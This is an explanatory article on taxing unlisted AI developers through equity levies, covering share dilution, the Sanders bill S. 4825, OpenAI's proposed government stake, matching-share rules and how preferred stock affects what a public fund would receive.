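# Levying equity on privately held and pre-IPO AI developers

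## What an equity levy is and which AI developers are still unlisted

An equity levy requires a company to give some of its own shares, instead of cash, to a state-owned fund that holds them for the country's citizens. In 2026 American politicians and AI executives began to discuss such transfers, some compulsory and some voluntary, for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Supporters argue that the public should own part of an industry that may become enormously valuable and may put many people out of work. Some of the companies are unlisted, meaning that their shares do not trade on a stock exchange, which makes a levy harder to design and collect.

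### How a company is owned

A company divides its ownership into shares. Someone who holds 1% of the shares owns 1% of the company and, in the simplest case, has 1% of the votes and a claim to 1% of any dividends, which are the payments a company makes to its shareholders. Shareholders can also get money by selling their shares.

Unlisted companies raise most of their money in funding rounds, in which they negotiate a price with a few chosen investors and issue new shares to them for cash. Founders and employees hold common stock, the ordinary shares whose holders are paid last when the company is sold or wound up. Investors in funding rounds usually receive preferred stock, which carries extra rights, typically including the right to recover a set sum before common stockholders receive anything.

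A private company's headline valuation is the price per share in its latest funding round multiplied by its total number of shares. Investors also call this the post-money valuation because it includes the cash raised in that round. Most news stories about how much a private company is "worth" use this number.

A hypothetical AI developer has 600 million common shares, held by its founders and staff, and 400 million preferred shares, which investors bought at $100 each. At $100 for each of its 1 billion shares, its headline valuation is $100 billion. Investors put in $40 billion of that. The other $60 billion comes from applying the preferred price to the common shares, which nobody bought at that price and which carry weaker rights.

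Suppose the company now issues 250 million new shares, raising the total from 1 billion to 1.25 billion. A founder with 100 million shares owned 10% of the company before and owns 8% now. This fall in an owner's percentage is called dilution. Existing owners accept it in a funding round because the company gets cash for the new shares, so they own a smaller part of a richer company.

Many companies eventually hold an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of their shares to the public. The shares then trade on an exchange, where buyers and sellers set a new price every few seconds.

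### How a levy differs from a purchase and from a tax on profits

An equity levy is a charge on a company's owners, which the company carries out by diluting them. If the 250 million new shares go to the state, it owns 20% of the enlarged company. This example assumes for now that every share is worth the same. If the state buys the new shares at $100 each, it pays in $25 billion, so the company is worth $125 billion and each share is still worth $100. If the state levies them instead, the company receives no cash. It is still worth $100 billion but now has 1,250 million shares, so each is worth $80. The old owners lose $20 on each of their 1,000 million shares, or $20 billion in all, and the public fund holds shares worth the same amount.

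The US government has recently acquired many company stakes by giving something in return. In August 2025 it took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel by converting grants under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories, into shares at $20.47 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* records that it also holds 15% of the rare-earth miner MP Materials, which makes the Department of Defense that company's largest shareholder. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts about 20 companies with some kind of federal stake.

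That method becomes expensive with the leading AI developers. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Mueller (2026), in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, that the higher the valuation, the more the government must spend for a meaningful stake. At OpenAI's headline valuation of $852 billion in its March 2026 round, 5% would cost about $42.6 billion. A levy would avoid that expense. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, goes further and argues that if the companies lose value, they will bear the losses and the federal government will not. This is true only in the sense that the government would not have spent public money on the shares. The fund's shares would still lose value along with everyone else's, and any payments that citizens had come to expect from them would fall too.

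A tax on profits raises nothing from a company that has none. Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI projections of a $14 billion loss for 2026 and $44 billion in losses between 2023 and 2029. An equity levy can still collect something of value from such a company, because its shares are already worth something to anyone who expects profits later. Unlike tax payments, shares also usually give their holder voting rights.

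An ordinary tax has the advantage of bringing in money a government can spend, whereas shares in a company that reinvests everything may pay nothing for years. Rinehart expects no dividends "in any normal sense for a very long time" and asks what an equity share would mean in that case. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that others have suggested taking a percentage of pre-tax income or taxing tokens, the small units of text in which AI companies meter use of their models. The corporate income tax already gives the US government a claim on 21% of whatever taxable profit these companies eventually make. So an equity levy makes most sense to people who doubt that Congress will be able or willing to tax those profits, or who want the voting rights that come with shares.

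### What changes when the company is unlisted

With a listed company, anyone can look up what the levied shares are worth, and the public fund can sell some of them the same day. Neither is true of the example company, whose $100 price came from one negotiation over preferred stock, possibly months ago. If the law sets the levy as a percentage of shares, the company can issue them without a price. But a price is still needed if the law exempts companies below a certain value or lets a company pay in cash, or if an auditor wants to know how much the public has received.

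An equity levy must also specify which class of shares it takes, because "five percent of the company" has no single meaning when the classes carry different rights. Suppose the preferred holders may take back their $100 a share first, and those claims total at least $40 billion. If a buyer pays $40 billion for the whole company, the preferred holders receive all of it, and a public fund with common stock gets nothing.

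Unlisted shares are also slow to sell. Holders often need the company's consent, and they have to find a buyer themselves or wait for the company to organise a sale. A fund could hold shares worth billions of dollars on paper and have no cash to distribute.

All of this would be easier after an IPO, but waiting has drawbacks, so a government has to choose when to collect. Tom's Hardware observes that a shareholding negotiated ahead of a listing would fix Washington's position before ownership widens. After a listing, a levy also dilutes pension funds and small savers who paid the market price, and they will object more loudly than a few venture investors would.

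### How the idea reached Washington

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, first pitched a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025. The proposal became public on 6 April 2026, when OpenAI released the policy paper behind its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The paper's many proposals included a Public Wealth Fund, which would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including people who own no investments. The paper did not settle how the fund would work, and Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*, a hostile reading, calls the mechanisms vague.

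On 2 June Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, announced a bill that would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time 50% tax in stock. On 5 June President Trump told reporters that he was considering federal stakes in AI companies, an arrangement that "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". Axios, in *Trump* (2026), reported that supporters within the industry had much smaller stakes in mind, of 1% to 5%. A 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion would still be worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026).

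Only the Sanders bill is an equity levy in the strict sense, because only it is compulsory. Trump and OpenAI both spoke of stakes that companies would agree to. At the start of July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake, and that Altman wanted every leading US developer to contribute the same share to a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The Next Web (2026) notes that OpenAI would donate the shares, so the government would pay nothing. A voluntary donation would still dilute existing owners as much as a levy of the same size, and if the donor is unlisted, it raises the same questions about price, share class and resale.

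Administration officials disagreed about where the shares should go. Mueller reported on 17 June that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use them to seed Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. Officials had not made a decision, and the meeting with chief executives that Trump had promised had not taken place.

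Other companies were less enthusiastic than OpenAI. Executives at Microsoft and Meta had rebuffed the idea, and Google and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had given no sign of joining a 5% scheme. Anthropic had shown some interest in the general aim and mentioned sovereign wealth funds and individual capital accounts in its own policy framework. Investors told Axios that the OpenAI offer looked like a publicity stunt or a "political move" to win favour with the White House.

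That suspicion points to a real weakness of negotiated stakes. At the time, the government was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models, and a shareholder with that power has a financial interest in the decision. A company that needs the government's approval may also find it hard to refuse it a stake. A uniform levy set by statute removes the bargaining, but the state would still be both regulator and owner. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, opposes both versions. Its *AI* adds that a single shareholder with seats on every rival's board would have reason to steer the industry as a whole and little reason to want any one company to beat the others.

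Both routes depend largely on Congress. The Intel stake relied on the CHIPS Act, and Axios expects that a deal with the AI developers would need its own legislation. The American Action Forum says Congress would at least have to establish the fund, name an agency with authority to hold the shares, and set rules for how to invest, when to sell and what to do with the proceeds.

In early July a person familiar with the talks still described them to Axios as very preliminary. By early December 2026 neither the White House nor any developer appears to have announced an agreement, a percentage or a fund to hold the shares. Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) on 18 June, and in August BillTrack50 (2026) still listed that day's referral to the Finance Committee as the last action. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by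 Sanders* had called the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

### Who is listed and who is not

The group of large unlisted AI developers has shrunk since Sanders announced his bill, when SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic were all private. SpaceX, the rocket company that had absorbed Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February, went public later in June and raised $75 billion. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest IPO on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

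| Developer | Home | Listing status |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | US | Listed for many years |
| xAI, as part of SpaceX | US | Listed since June 2026 |
| Anthropic | US | Listed since 19 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | US | Unlisted; expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027 |
| Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab | US | Unlisted at the start of 2026 |
| Mistral AI | France | Unlisted at the start of 2026 |
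| Zhipu, MiniMax | China | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | China | Unlisted at the start of 2026 |

Even when an AI developer is part of a listed company, a levy on that company's shares can also take a stake in its other businesses. Nobody can buy shares in xAI alone, so a public fund that received SpaceX stock would also hold a stake in its rocket and satellite businesses. Similarly, stock in Google or Amazon would include a stake in Google's advertising or Amazon's warehouses.

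Some smaller developers are hard to value because they have very little price history. DeepSeek grew with funding from High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund, so it began without a funding-round price as a rough guide to its value. The American proposals target US companies and so would not cover DeepSeek or Mistral. A French or Chinese levy would have to solve the same problems under different company law.

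For a US levy, then, OpenAI matters most, and it may not stay unlisted for long. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June, days after Anthropic (Dina 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). A confidential filing lets the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, review a draft prospectus before it becomes public, and doesn't commit the company to a listing date. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By November its president, Greg Brockman, was saying that the company expected to be ready in 2027, as Kitson (2026) reported from a conference in California in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. On that timetable, a levy that Congress passed next year could apply to OpenAI either before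 or after its IPO.

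## Setting the levy and protecting it in later funding rounds

A legislature can set an equity levy as a percentage of the company or as a sum of money. Only a levy set as a sum of money requires someone to value the company before it can issue the shares.

### Percentages and sums of money

To work out a percentage levy, a company needs only a count of its own shares. Suppose it has N shares and the law gives the public fund a fraction s of the company. If the company issues x new shares to the fund, the total rises to N + x and the fund owns x/(N + x). Setting that equal to s and solving for x gives:

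x = N·s/(1 − s)

Dividing by 1 − s accounts for the increase in total shares when the company issues new ones. If the example company, which has 1 billion shares, issued only 5% of that number, the fund would own 50 million of 1,050 million shares, or 4.76%. To give the fund 5%, the company would have to issue 52.6 million. The shortfall grows with the rate. At a 50% levy, issuing 500 million shares would give the fund only a third of the company, so the company would have to issue 1 billion.

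| Fund's percentage | New shares | Value of each share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.6 million | $95 |
| 10% | 111.1 million | $90 |
| 20% | 250 million | $80 |
| 50% | 1 billion | $50 |

The last column starts from $100 a share and treats all shares as equally valuable, which keeps the arithmetic simple here and in the examples below.

Even a share count can be disputed, because unlisted companies have often promised shares they have not yet issued, through staff options or loans that convert into stock. Suppose the example company owes its staff another 100 million shares. If the law ignores these shares, a 50% levy takes 1 billion new shares, and the fund's stake drops to 47.6% when the staff receive theirs. If the law counts them from the start, the levy takes 1.1 billion.

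Suppose the law instead requires $5 billion, payable in shares. If the company is worth $100 billion, the fund should get 5% of it, or 52.6 million shares. But that valuation treats the founders' common stock as if it were preferred. An appraiser who put a lower value on the common stock might value the whole company at $60 billion, in which case the fund should get 8.3%, or 90.9 million shares. The owners would argue for the high figure and the tax authority for the low one, the reverse of the usual dispute over a wealth tax. If the figure were wrong, the fund would own too much or too little of the company.

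If a law set the levy at 5% of the company's value, payable in shares at that same valuation, the valuation would cancel out, leaving an ordinary percentage levy. Defining the levy as a sum of money therefore mainly suits a government that wants a fixed amount of revenue or wants to let companies pay in cash.

### Bearer-Friend and Polcz's proposal

The levy that reached Congress began as a proposal in a 2025 law review article, *Sharing the Algorithm*, by two American law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz. They proposed a one-time tax, payable in equity, on companies that own generative AI. They wanted to compensate the public for data that the companies had used without permission and for jobs that AI may destroy, and to give the public a say in how the companies behave. The levy would also reach foreign investors more easily than the corporate income tax does, because new shares dilute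 foreign and domestic owners alike.

The professors suggest several kinds of equity a company could hand over. The simplest option is to copy the company's existing structure, so that the fund receives the same proportion of every class of share. Companies already know how to issue those shares. But the fund's voting power would vary with how each company had arranged its share classes, and the fund would also acquire a stake in any part of the company's business unrelated to AI.

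Alternatively, each company could move its AI into a separate entity and give the fund a percentage of it. The public would then own part of the AI alone, on similar terms at every company. But the fund might be the only outside owner, with no other investors to check whether the parent company was diverting profits, and it might be unable to sell its stake. Unlisted developers already pose this problem, and the design would extend it to listed groups such as Google.

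In one variant, each company would issue a new type of interest without using the separate entity, and the statute would define the board seats, votes or profit rights attached to it. Congress would have to write a version for each legal form because some AI developers are partnerships or limited liability companies and have no stock.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz leave the choice of rate to politicians, who would have to balance conflicting aims. They write that the ideal rate would give the public an adequate voice and enough profit to compensate the people AI has harmed, while driving away as little private investment as possible. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) describes a more mechanical approach from earlier work by the economist Dean Baker, who would replace the corporate income tax with government ownership at the same percentage, currently 21%.

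They are firmer that the government should not have control, so they propose a one-time tax. Even a low rate, if collected every year, would eventually give the government a controlling stake. Santens's *How Do We Pay for Universal Basic Income?* proposes such a yearly tax, with large companies issuing 1.5% more shares to the public each year. If the public fund never sold any, it would own about a quarter of each company after 20 years and half after 47. Avi-Yonah, a tax professor at the University of Michigan, objects that yearly levies could dilute private owners completely and would look odd in years when a company made no profit.

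The article has no separate rule for unlisted companies. In an interview for Tax Notes' *Taxing Generative AI*, Bearer-Friend gave the main reason they might not need one. The tax is a proportion of ownership, and the board already keeps careful track of how much ownership it has sold, so nobody has to value the firm. This is right about collecting the shares, but it doesn't settle whether a court would accept the tax.

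The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but not for money it collects in tax. One test courts have used to tell the two apart is fungibility, meaning whether one unit is as good as any other, as with dollars. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call this the most substantial legal hurdle. They answer that financial transactions conventionally treat publicly traded stock as equivalent to cash, although no court has tested the point. Their argument fits shares in the example company poorly, because those shares have no public price and their owners can seldom sell them.

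They also separate three questions: whether the government may tax something other than cash, whether people may pay a tax in something other than cash, and whether the bill itself may be calculated that way. They regard only the last as seriously open, and a percentage levy depends on it. Their best precedent is *Leonard v. Earle*, a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland assess and collect a tax in oyster shells. Shells were ordinary goods with a ready market, however, and *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) points out that Congress has never used its taxing power to take part ownership of a company. If a court called the levy a taking, the government would have to value the unlisted company after all and pay the owners fair market value for their shares.

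### What S. 4825 would require

Sanders' bill copies the existing share classes and sets the rate at 50%. In GW Today's *How Could Tax Policy Mitigate Harms Caused by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Bearer-Friend said that the legislation builds on their idea, but that they had never specified a rate. A 50% stake is hard to reconcile with their wish to avoid a controlling interest, because a fund with half the votes could block any decision that needed a majority and would need only one small ally to pass one.

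The tax in the U.S. Senate text applies to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million in annual gross receipts from AI. Those receipts cover data centres, computing hardware, advanced robotics and "AI services", defined as developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Companies under common control count as one, so a developer cannot avoid the tax by splitting its sales between subsidiaries.

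Revenue is a convenient test for unlisted companies because the tax authority can read it from their accounts, but it misses some valuable ones. A research company with no sales could have a headline valuation of tens of billions of dollars and owe nothing. Santens adds a valuation threshold to catch high-value private firms with little revenue, but this requires valuing them before deciding whether they owe the tax.

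The levy also jumps from nothing to half of a company's equity once its AI revenue passes $200 million. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggested exempting small firms and mentioned graduated rates as a possibility, but the bill adopts only the exemption. Anyone investing in a start-up that hoped to pass the threshold would expect a 10% stake to become 5%, and would pay less for it. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the bill "a war on building startups in America", according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*.

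Immediately after a company pays the levy, the government must hold 50% of all its outstanding equity, split among share classes in the same proportions as just before the payment. The example company would issue 600 million common and 400 million preferred shares to the fund, doubling its total to 2 billion. The fund would thus get preferred stock, with its extra rights, without having paid for it.

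Under the bill, all the shares must be new. In the Tax Notes interview, Bearer-Friend had said that a company might instead buy back old shares and contribute those. For a 50% levy, the example company would need about $50 billion to do so, and the cash would go to departing shareholders instead of research.

It also overrides any charter limit on how many shares the company may issue and any requirement for shareholder approval. This matters especially in unlisted companies, where investors from earlier rounds often hold a veto over new preferred stock. The override covers the charter, bylaws and any "other governing document", but it is less clear whether that includes the separate contracts investors sign with the company.

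Preferred stock commonly carries an anti-dilution clause, which could cause more trouble. The clause improves the rate at which preferred stock converts into common stock if the company later issues shares at a lower price, and the levy's shares are free. The bill overrides terms that would block the issue but does not expressly rule out this adjustment. If the adjustment applied, founders and staff would bear some of the cost that should fall on preferred investors. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence to the bill that rules out the adjustment for levy shares.

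The tax takes effect 90 days after enactment. Companies with other businesses have those 90 days to separate their AI operations, and the tax then applies only to the separated AI company. A developer that meets the definition later has 90 days from that date to separate its AI operations.

The separation rule could disrupt even an unlisted company that does nothing but AI. The rule bars such a company from being "held by any entity engaged in any business other than" AI. Read literally, that would give Microsoft, which also sells office software, three months to sell its stake in OpenAI, whose shares have no public market. Congress may have meant the rule to cover only controlling owners, but the bill does not limit it to them.

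For purposes of the levy, the bill treats unlisted companies exactly like listed ones. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), a critical account from a libertarian magazine, also notes that the bill makes no distinction between private and public ownership. The drafters could treat them alike because neither the revenue test nor the percentage requires a share price. The bill calculates the penalty for an underpayment the same way, using 60% in place of 50%. A 60% stake in the example company would take 1.5 billion new shares.

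The fund would still have to be valued, because its value would limit annual spending. Each year Congress could appropriate up to 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs, for direct payments to citizens and for services such as health care. The Treasury would calculate that average from the fund's value at the end of each month. For shares with no readily ascertainable market price, it could use the most recent transaction price, an appraisal or another reasonable method of its choosing, and would have to update the figure at least once a year.

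Straight after the levy, the most recent transaction price would overstate the value of the fund's stake. Investors in the example company paid $100 a share when it had 1 billion shares. At that price, the fund's 1 billion new shares would be worth $100 billion, which is the value of the whole company. The levy has doubled the share count, so the Treasury would need to halve the price to $50. That reduces the fund's stake to $50 billion and the 5% payout from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. Because the bill requires only an annual update, the Treasury could also use one old price for all twelve month-end values.

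An error here does less lasting damage than it would in a levy fixed in dollars. It makes one year's payout too large or too small, but the fund's percentage stays the same and the Treasury can correct the next year's payout. Finding the cash for the payout is a separate difficulty, because under the bill no distribution may require a sale of shares.

### Why later funding rounds shrink the fund's stake

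AI developers raise money repeatedly. Each time a company sells new shares amounting to 10% of the enlarged company, existing shareholders who do not buy keep 90% of their previous percentage. After five such rounds, a fund that started with 50% has 29.5%, and one that started with 5% has just under 3%. Investors in very young companies expect to be diluted more. One estimates in SaaStr's *My Takes on This Week's 20VC* that, after later rounds, a first investor's real entry price is about four times the headline price, equivalent to keeping a quarter of the original stake. A mature developer with a very high valuation can usually raise what it needs by selling a smaller percentage of its shares.

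The fund's percentage can fall without the fund losing money. Suppose the fund owns half of the example company, which now has 2 billion shares worth $50 each, and the company raises $10 billion by selling 200 million new shares at that price. The fund's stake falls to 45.5%, but the new cash raises the company's value from $100 billion to $110 billion, so its stake is still worth $50 billion.

The fund loses voting power when the company issues new shares, and it would also lose money if the company sold them for less than they were worth. Managers could do this deliberately by offering cheap shares to friendly investors. A fund has three broad options: accept the dilution, buy into each round, or receive free shares to match those the company sells. The table shows the effect of each in the $10 billion round.

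| | Before the round | Fund accepts dilution | Fund buys half the round | Fund gets free matching shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund | $50bn (50%) | $50bn (45.5%) | $55bn (50%), having paid $5bn | $55bn (50%) |
| Earlier private owners | $50bn (50%) | $50bn (45.5%) | $50bn (45.5%) | $45bn (40.9%) |
| New investors | None | $10bn (9.1%) | $5bn (4.5%) | $10bn (9.1%) |
| Whole company | $100bn | $110bn | $110bn | $110bn |

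Accepting dilution is reasonable for a small holder. A 5% stake would fall to 4.5% in this round, and neither stake gives the fund much power. The law could still guard against cheap sales by giving the fund extra shares whenever the company issued stock below a reference price. Preferred investors have similar protection and can use the price they paid as the reference. The fund paid nothing, so someone would have to set a reference price for it, which would again require a valuation.

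If the government mainly wants control, it could secure that separately. Avi-Yonah favours a golden share, a special share that gives the state particular powers however little of the company it owns. Ordinary dilution would not weaken those powers, though it would still shrink the fund's claim on profits.

Private investors often negotiate the right to buy enough of each new round to keep their percentage. A law could give a public fund the same right. This would not harm other owners, because the fund would pay the same price as everyone else. In the example, though, the fund would need $5 billion, and a fund full of unlisted shares may have almost no cash. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest borrowing against the shares to raise money without selling them, and a fund could spend the loan on new stock. But public money would then be at risk, and supporters could no longer say that the stake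 cost taxpayers nothing.

### Free matching shares

S. 4825 adopts matching. Whenever a company issues more equity after the initial tax, it owes another tax, calculated the same way, on only the new shares. For every share it sells to an investor, it must give the fund one of the same class. Shares given to the fund are exempt, because otherwise each match would trigger another.

In the example, new investors would expect the company to give the fund matching shares, so they would no longer pay $50 a share. They want their $10 billion to buy shares worth $10 billion after the round. The company will then be worth $110 billion. The fund's half will be worth $55 billion and the new investors' shares $10 billion, which leaves $45 billion for the earlier private owners' 1 billion shares, or $45 a share. The company sells about 222 million shares at that price and gives the fund the same number.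 The new investors' shares are worth what they paid, so the fund's $5 billion gain comes entirely from the earlier private owners.

The round had not reduced the value of the fund's holding, so matching works as a second levy, equal to half of the money the company raises. Sanders and his supporters describe the tax as one-time, but Bearer-Friend said in the Tax Notes interview that it would be one-time "unless firms then issue new equity interests".

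The matching rule also covers shares for staff. AI companies pay many employees partly in stock, and the fund would receive a matching share whenever an employee's award turned into an actual share, even if the company had promised it years before the law passed. The initial levy can therefore ignore promised shares, whose final number is uncertain. Matching shifts the cost of stock pay onto private owners. If the company delivered shares worth $1 billion to its staff, the other owners would give up nearly all of that value, instead of splitting it about equally with the fund as they would without matching. The fund would bear half the cost if the company paid the staff $1 billion in cash, so private owners would have good reason to prefer cash salaries.

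The bill treats buybacks differently. It does not let repurchases reduce the number of shares used to calculate the tax, which discourages a company from buying out some of its owners just before the levy. But it does not make the fund give anything back when a company later buys shares from private owners. If the example company bought back 200 million privately held shares, the fund's 1 billion shares would become 55.6% of the total. If the company later sold another 200 million, it would have to issue the same number to the fund, which would still have 54.5%. As long as the fund does not sell, 50% is therefore closer to a minimum, although the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* describes the government's stake as permanently fixed at that level.

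### What matching does to the cost of raising money

Private owners normally benefit from a funding round if each new dollar adds more than a dollar to the company's value, but with 50% matching, each dollar has to add more than two. In the example, their shares are worth $50 billion before the round. If the company spends the $10 billion it raises on a data centre that adds $20 billion to its value, it is worth $120 billion. The fund's share is worth $60 billion and the new investors' $10 billion, which leaves the earlier owners with the same $50 billion. A data centre that added $15 billion would be a good investment for the company as a whole, but the earlier owners would lose $2.5 billion if the company sold shares to build it.

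Each dollar raised must add 1/(1 − s) dollars, where s is the fraction that matching protects. That is $2.00 at 50%, $1.25 at 20% and about $1.05 at 5%. The matching rule could therefore stop worthwhile projects under the Sanders bill, but it would have little effect under a levy of the size that OpenAI has discussed.

The fund, by contrast, gains from almost every share sale, including wasteful ones, because it gets half of any new money without contributing. If the company raised $10 billion and spent it on something that added only $2 billion to its value, the fund would be $1 billion richer and the earlier private owners $9 billion poorer. The bill would also give the fund seats on the board that votes on such decisions.

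Companies would probably borrow more to avoid the cost of matching, since the bill defines equity as stock or a partnership interest, which excludes ordinary loans. More debt is risky for a developer with large losses and uncertain revenue. Buying another company with shares would also cost private owners more, because the fund would receive a matching share for each one given to the seller.

Phillip Magness, an economist at the Independent Institute, told The Center Square that a tax of this kind could push a highly mobile industry offshore. S. 4825 addresses the simplest way to leave, which is a takeover by a foreign company. An American AI developer taken over this way generally remains American for tax purposes if its old shareholders keep more than half of it, or if its managers stay in the US and it does substantial business there. These rules would not cover founders who start their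 companies abroad.

Supporters reply that the levy falls on the people best able to pay. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, a 2026 essay defending the bill, Bearer-Friend and Polcz say that shareholders would bear most of the cost, and that a tax set by statute would be more predictable for the industry than private bargains with the White House. In their original article, they acknowledge that dilution makes AI a less appealing investment, and they expect less investment as a result. They consider this a smaller danger than the harms AI is already causing, and think the rewards are probably large enough to keep investors interested.

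The enormous sums that AI developers have raised this year lend some support to that last claim, but those investors were not facing a matching rule. Predictability helps, because investors can price a known charge more easily than a president's next demand, but it does not make the charge smaller. Investors might also doubt that the rate would stay the same. Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* warns that a government that has taken shares once may do so again, and that investors may leave early as a result.

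The argument about ability to pay is stronger for the initial levy than for matching. The initial levy falls on shares that people already own, after the company has spent the money they invested. Matching applies to money that investors can still put elsewhere. A legislature that wanted a large stake without discouraging new investment could match only shares issued below a fair price and let the fund's percentage fall when outsiders paid in full, but it would need a way to determine the fair price.

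## Choosing which shares the public fund receives

A 5% levy would require the example company to issue 52.6 million new shares, as common stock, preferred stock or a mixture. If the company later sells for a high price, the fund receives the same amount whichever type it holds. If the company sells for a low price, the fund receives either a few billion dollars or nothing, depending on the type.

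### What preferred stock adds

Investors negotiate the terms of preferred stock in each funding round, so the terms differ between companies and rounds. The most important term is usually the liquidation preference, which is the right to be repaid before common stockholders. A one-times preference returns the price the investor paid, which in the example is $100 a share, or $40 billion in total.

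Holders of preferred stock can usually also convert each share into common stock, at first one for one. Holders of non-participating preferred must choose between the two rights. In the example, before any levy, they would convert if the company sold for more than $100 billion, because each of its 1 billion shares would then receive more than $100. Holders of participating preferred take their $100 a share and then split what remains with the common stockholders. In a $60 billion sale, non-participating investors receive $40 billion. Participating investors receive that $40 billion plus 40% of the other $20 billion, for a total of $48 billion.

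Some rounds rank ahead of others. Suppose the example company had sold its preferred stock in two rounds of $20 billion each, and a buyer then paid $30 billion for the company. If the rounds rank equally, each group of investors gets $15 billion. If the newer round ranks first, its investors get $20 billion and the earlier ones $10 billion.

The anti-dilution clauses that a levy could trigger work by lowering the conversion price, which determines how many common shares each preferred share becomes. A common version uses a weighted average:

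new conversion price = old conversion price × (A + B)/(A + C)

A is the number of shares before the issue, B is the number that the new money would have bought at the old conversion price, and C is the number of new shares. A levy brings in no money, so B is zero. A 50% levy on the example company would cut the conversion price from $100 to $50, so each preferred share would convert into two common shares. If the fund's preferred stock received the same adjustment, private investors would own 28.6% of the company after conversion instead of 20%, and founders and staff would own 21.4% instead of 30%. A harsher version, called a full ratchet, resets the conversion price to the price of the new shares. Because the levy shares are free, the conversion price would fall to zero and preferred stock would convert into an unlimited number of common shares. A law that rules out the adjustment should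 cover both versions.

Preferred holders, voting as a separate class, can often veto a sale of the company or the issue of new stock that would rank ahead of theirs. A fund would need half of the class to block a majority vote by itself, so holding 5% would not give it a veto.

Investors usually get the right to see accounts and budgets from a separate contract, so the right does not pass with the shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the investors' rights agreement separately from the charter and bylaws among the documents Anthropic filed for its IPO. A fund could therefore hold the same stock as a venture investor and receive much less information. S. 4825 partly solves this by giving the fund board seats. A 5% levy without board seats should make the fund a party to the investors' rights agreement.

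### What the fund would receive in a sale

The table shows how much of a buyer's payment the fund would receive after a 5% levy. It assumes that all preferred stock ranks equally and has a one-times, non-participating liquidation preference, and that any new preferred share has the same $100 preference as the old ones.

| Fund's 52.6 million shares | Sale at $30bn | Sale at $60bn | Sale at $200bn |
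|---|---|---|---|
| All common | Nothing | $1.6bn (2.7%) | $10bn (5%) |
| 5% of every class | $1.5bn (5%) | $3bn (5%) | $10bn (5%) |
| All preferred | $3.5bn (11.6%) | $5.3bn (8.8%) | $10bn (5%) |

In a $60 billion sale, the preferred investors take their $40 billion first. If the fund has only common stock, the remaining $20 billion is divided among 652.6 million common shares, at about $30.65 each. In a $200 billion sale, all the preferred investors convert to common stock and every share receives $190. If the preferred stock were participating, a fund with common stock would get only $1 billion from the $60 billion sale and $8 billion from the $200 billion sale. Its share of the proceeds would never quite reach 5%, however high the price.

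These differences matter less when investors have put in little money relative to the company's value. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed for its IPO. Even if every dollar had carried a one-times preference, the total would have been about 15% of its $965 billion headline valuation in May, compared with 40% in the example. Preferences also normally disappear at an IPO, when preferred stock converts into common. The choice of class therefore matters mostly if a developer fails, or is sold cheaply, before it lists.

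### Four ways to choose the shares

Common stock is the simplest type of share to issue and carries no claim to money the fund never invested. But the public would be paid last, and in a $60 billion sale the fund's $1.6 billion would come entirely from founders and staff. Common stock is also easy to game. After the levy, the company could raise $10 billion by selling preferred stock with a two-times preference, which would put another $20 billion of claims ahead of the fund's. Founders who saw the levy coming could also exchange some of their common stock for preferred.

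A class-by-class levy, the method in S. 4825, is much harder to game this way. If the fund holds 5% of each class, it gets 5% of whatever shareholders receive, however they divide it between the classes, so the owners gain nothing by moving value from common to preferred. To reduce the fund's portion, they would have to move value into a class created after the levy or into a claim that is not yet a share. The main drawback is complexity, because a company that has raised money many times may have a dozen kinds of preferred stock.

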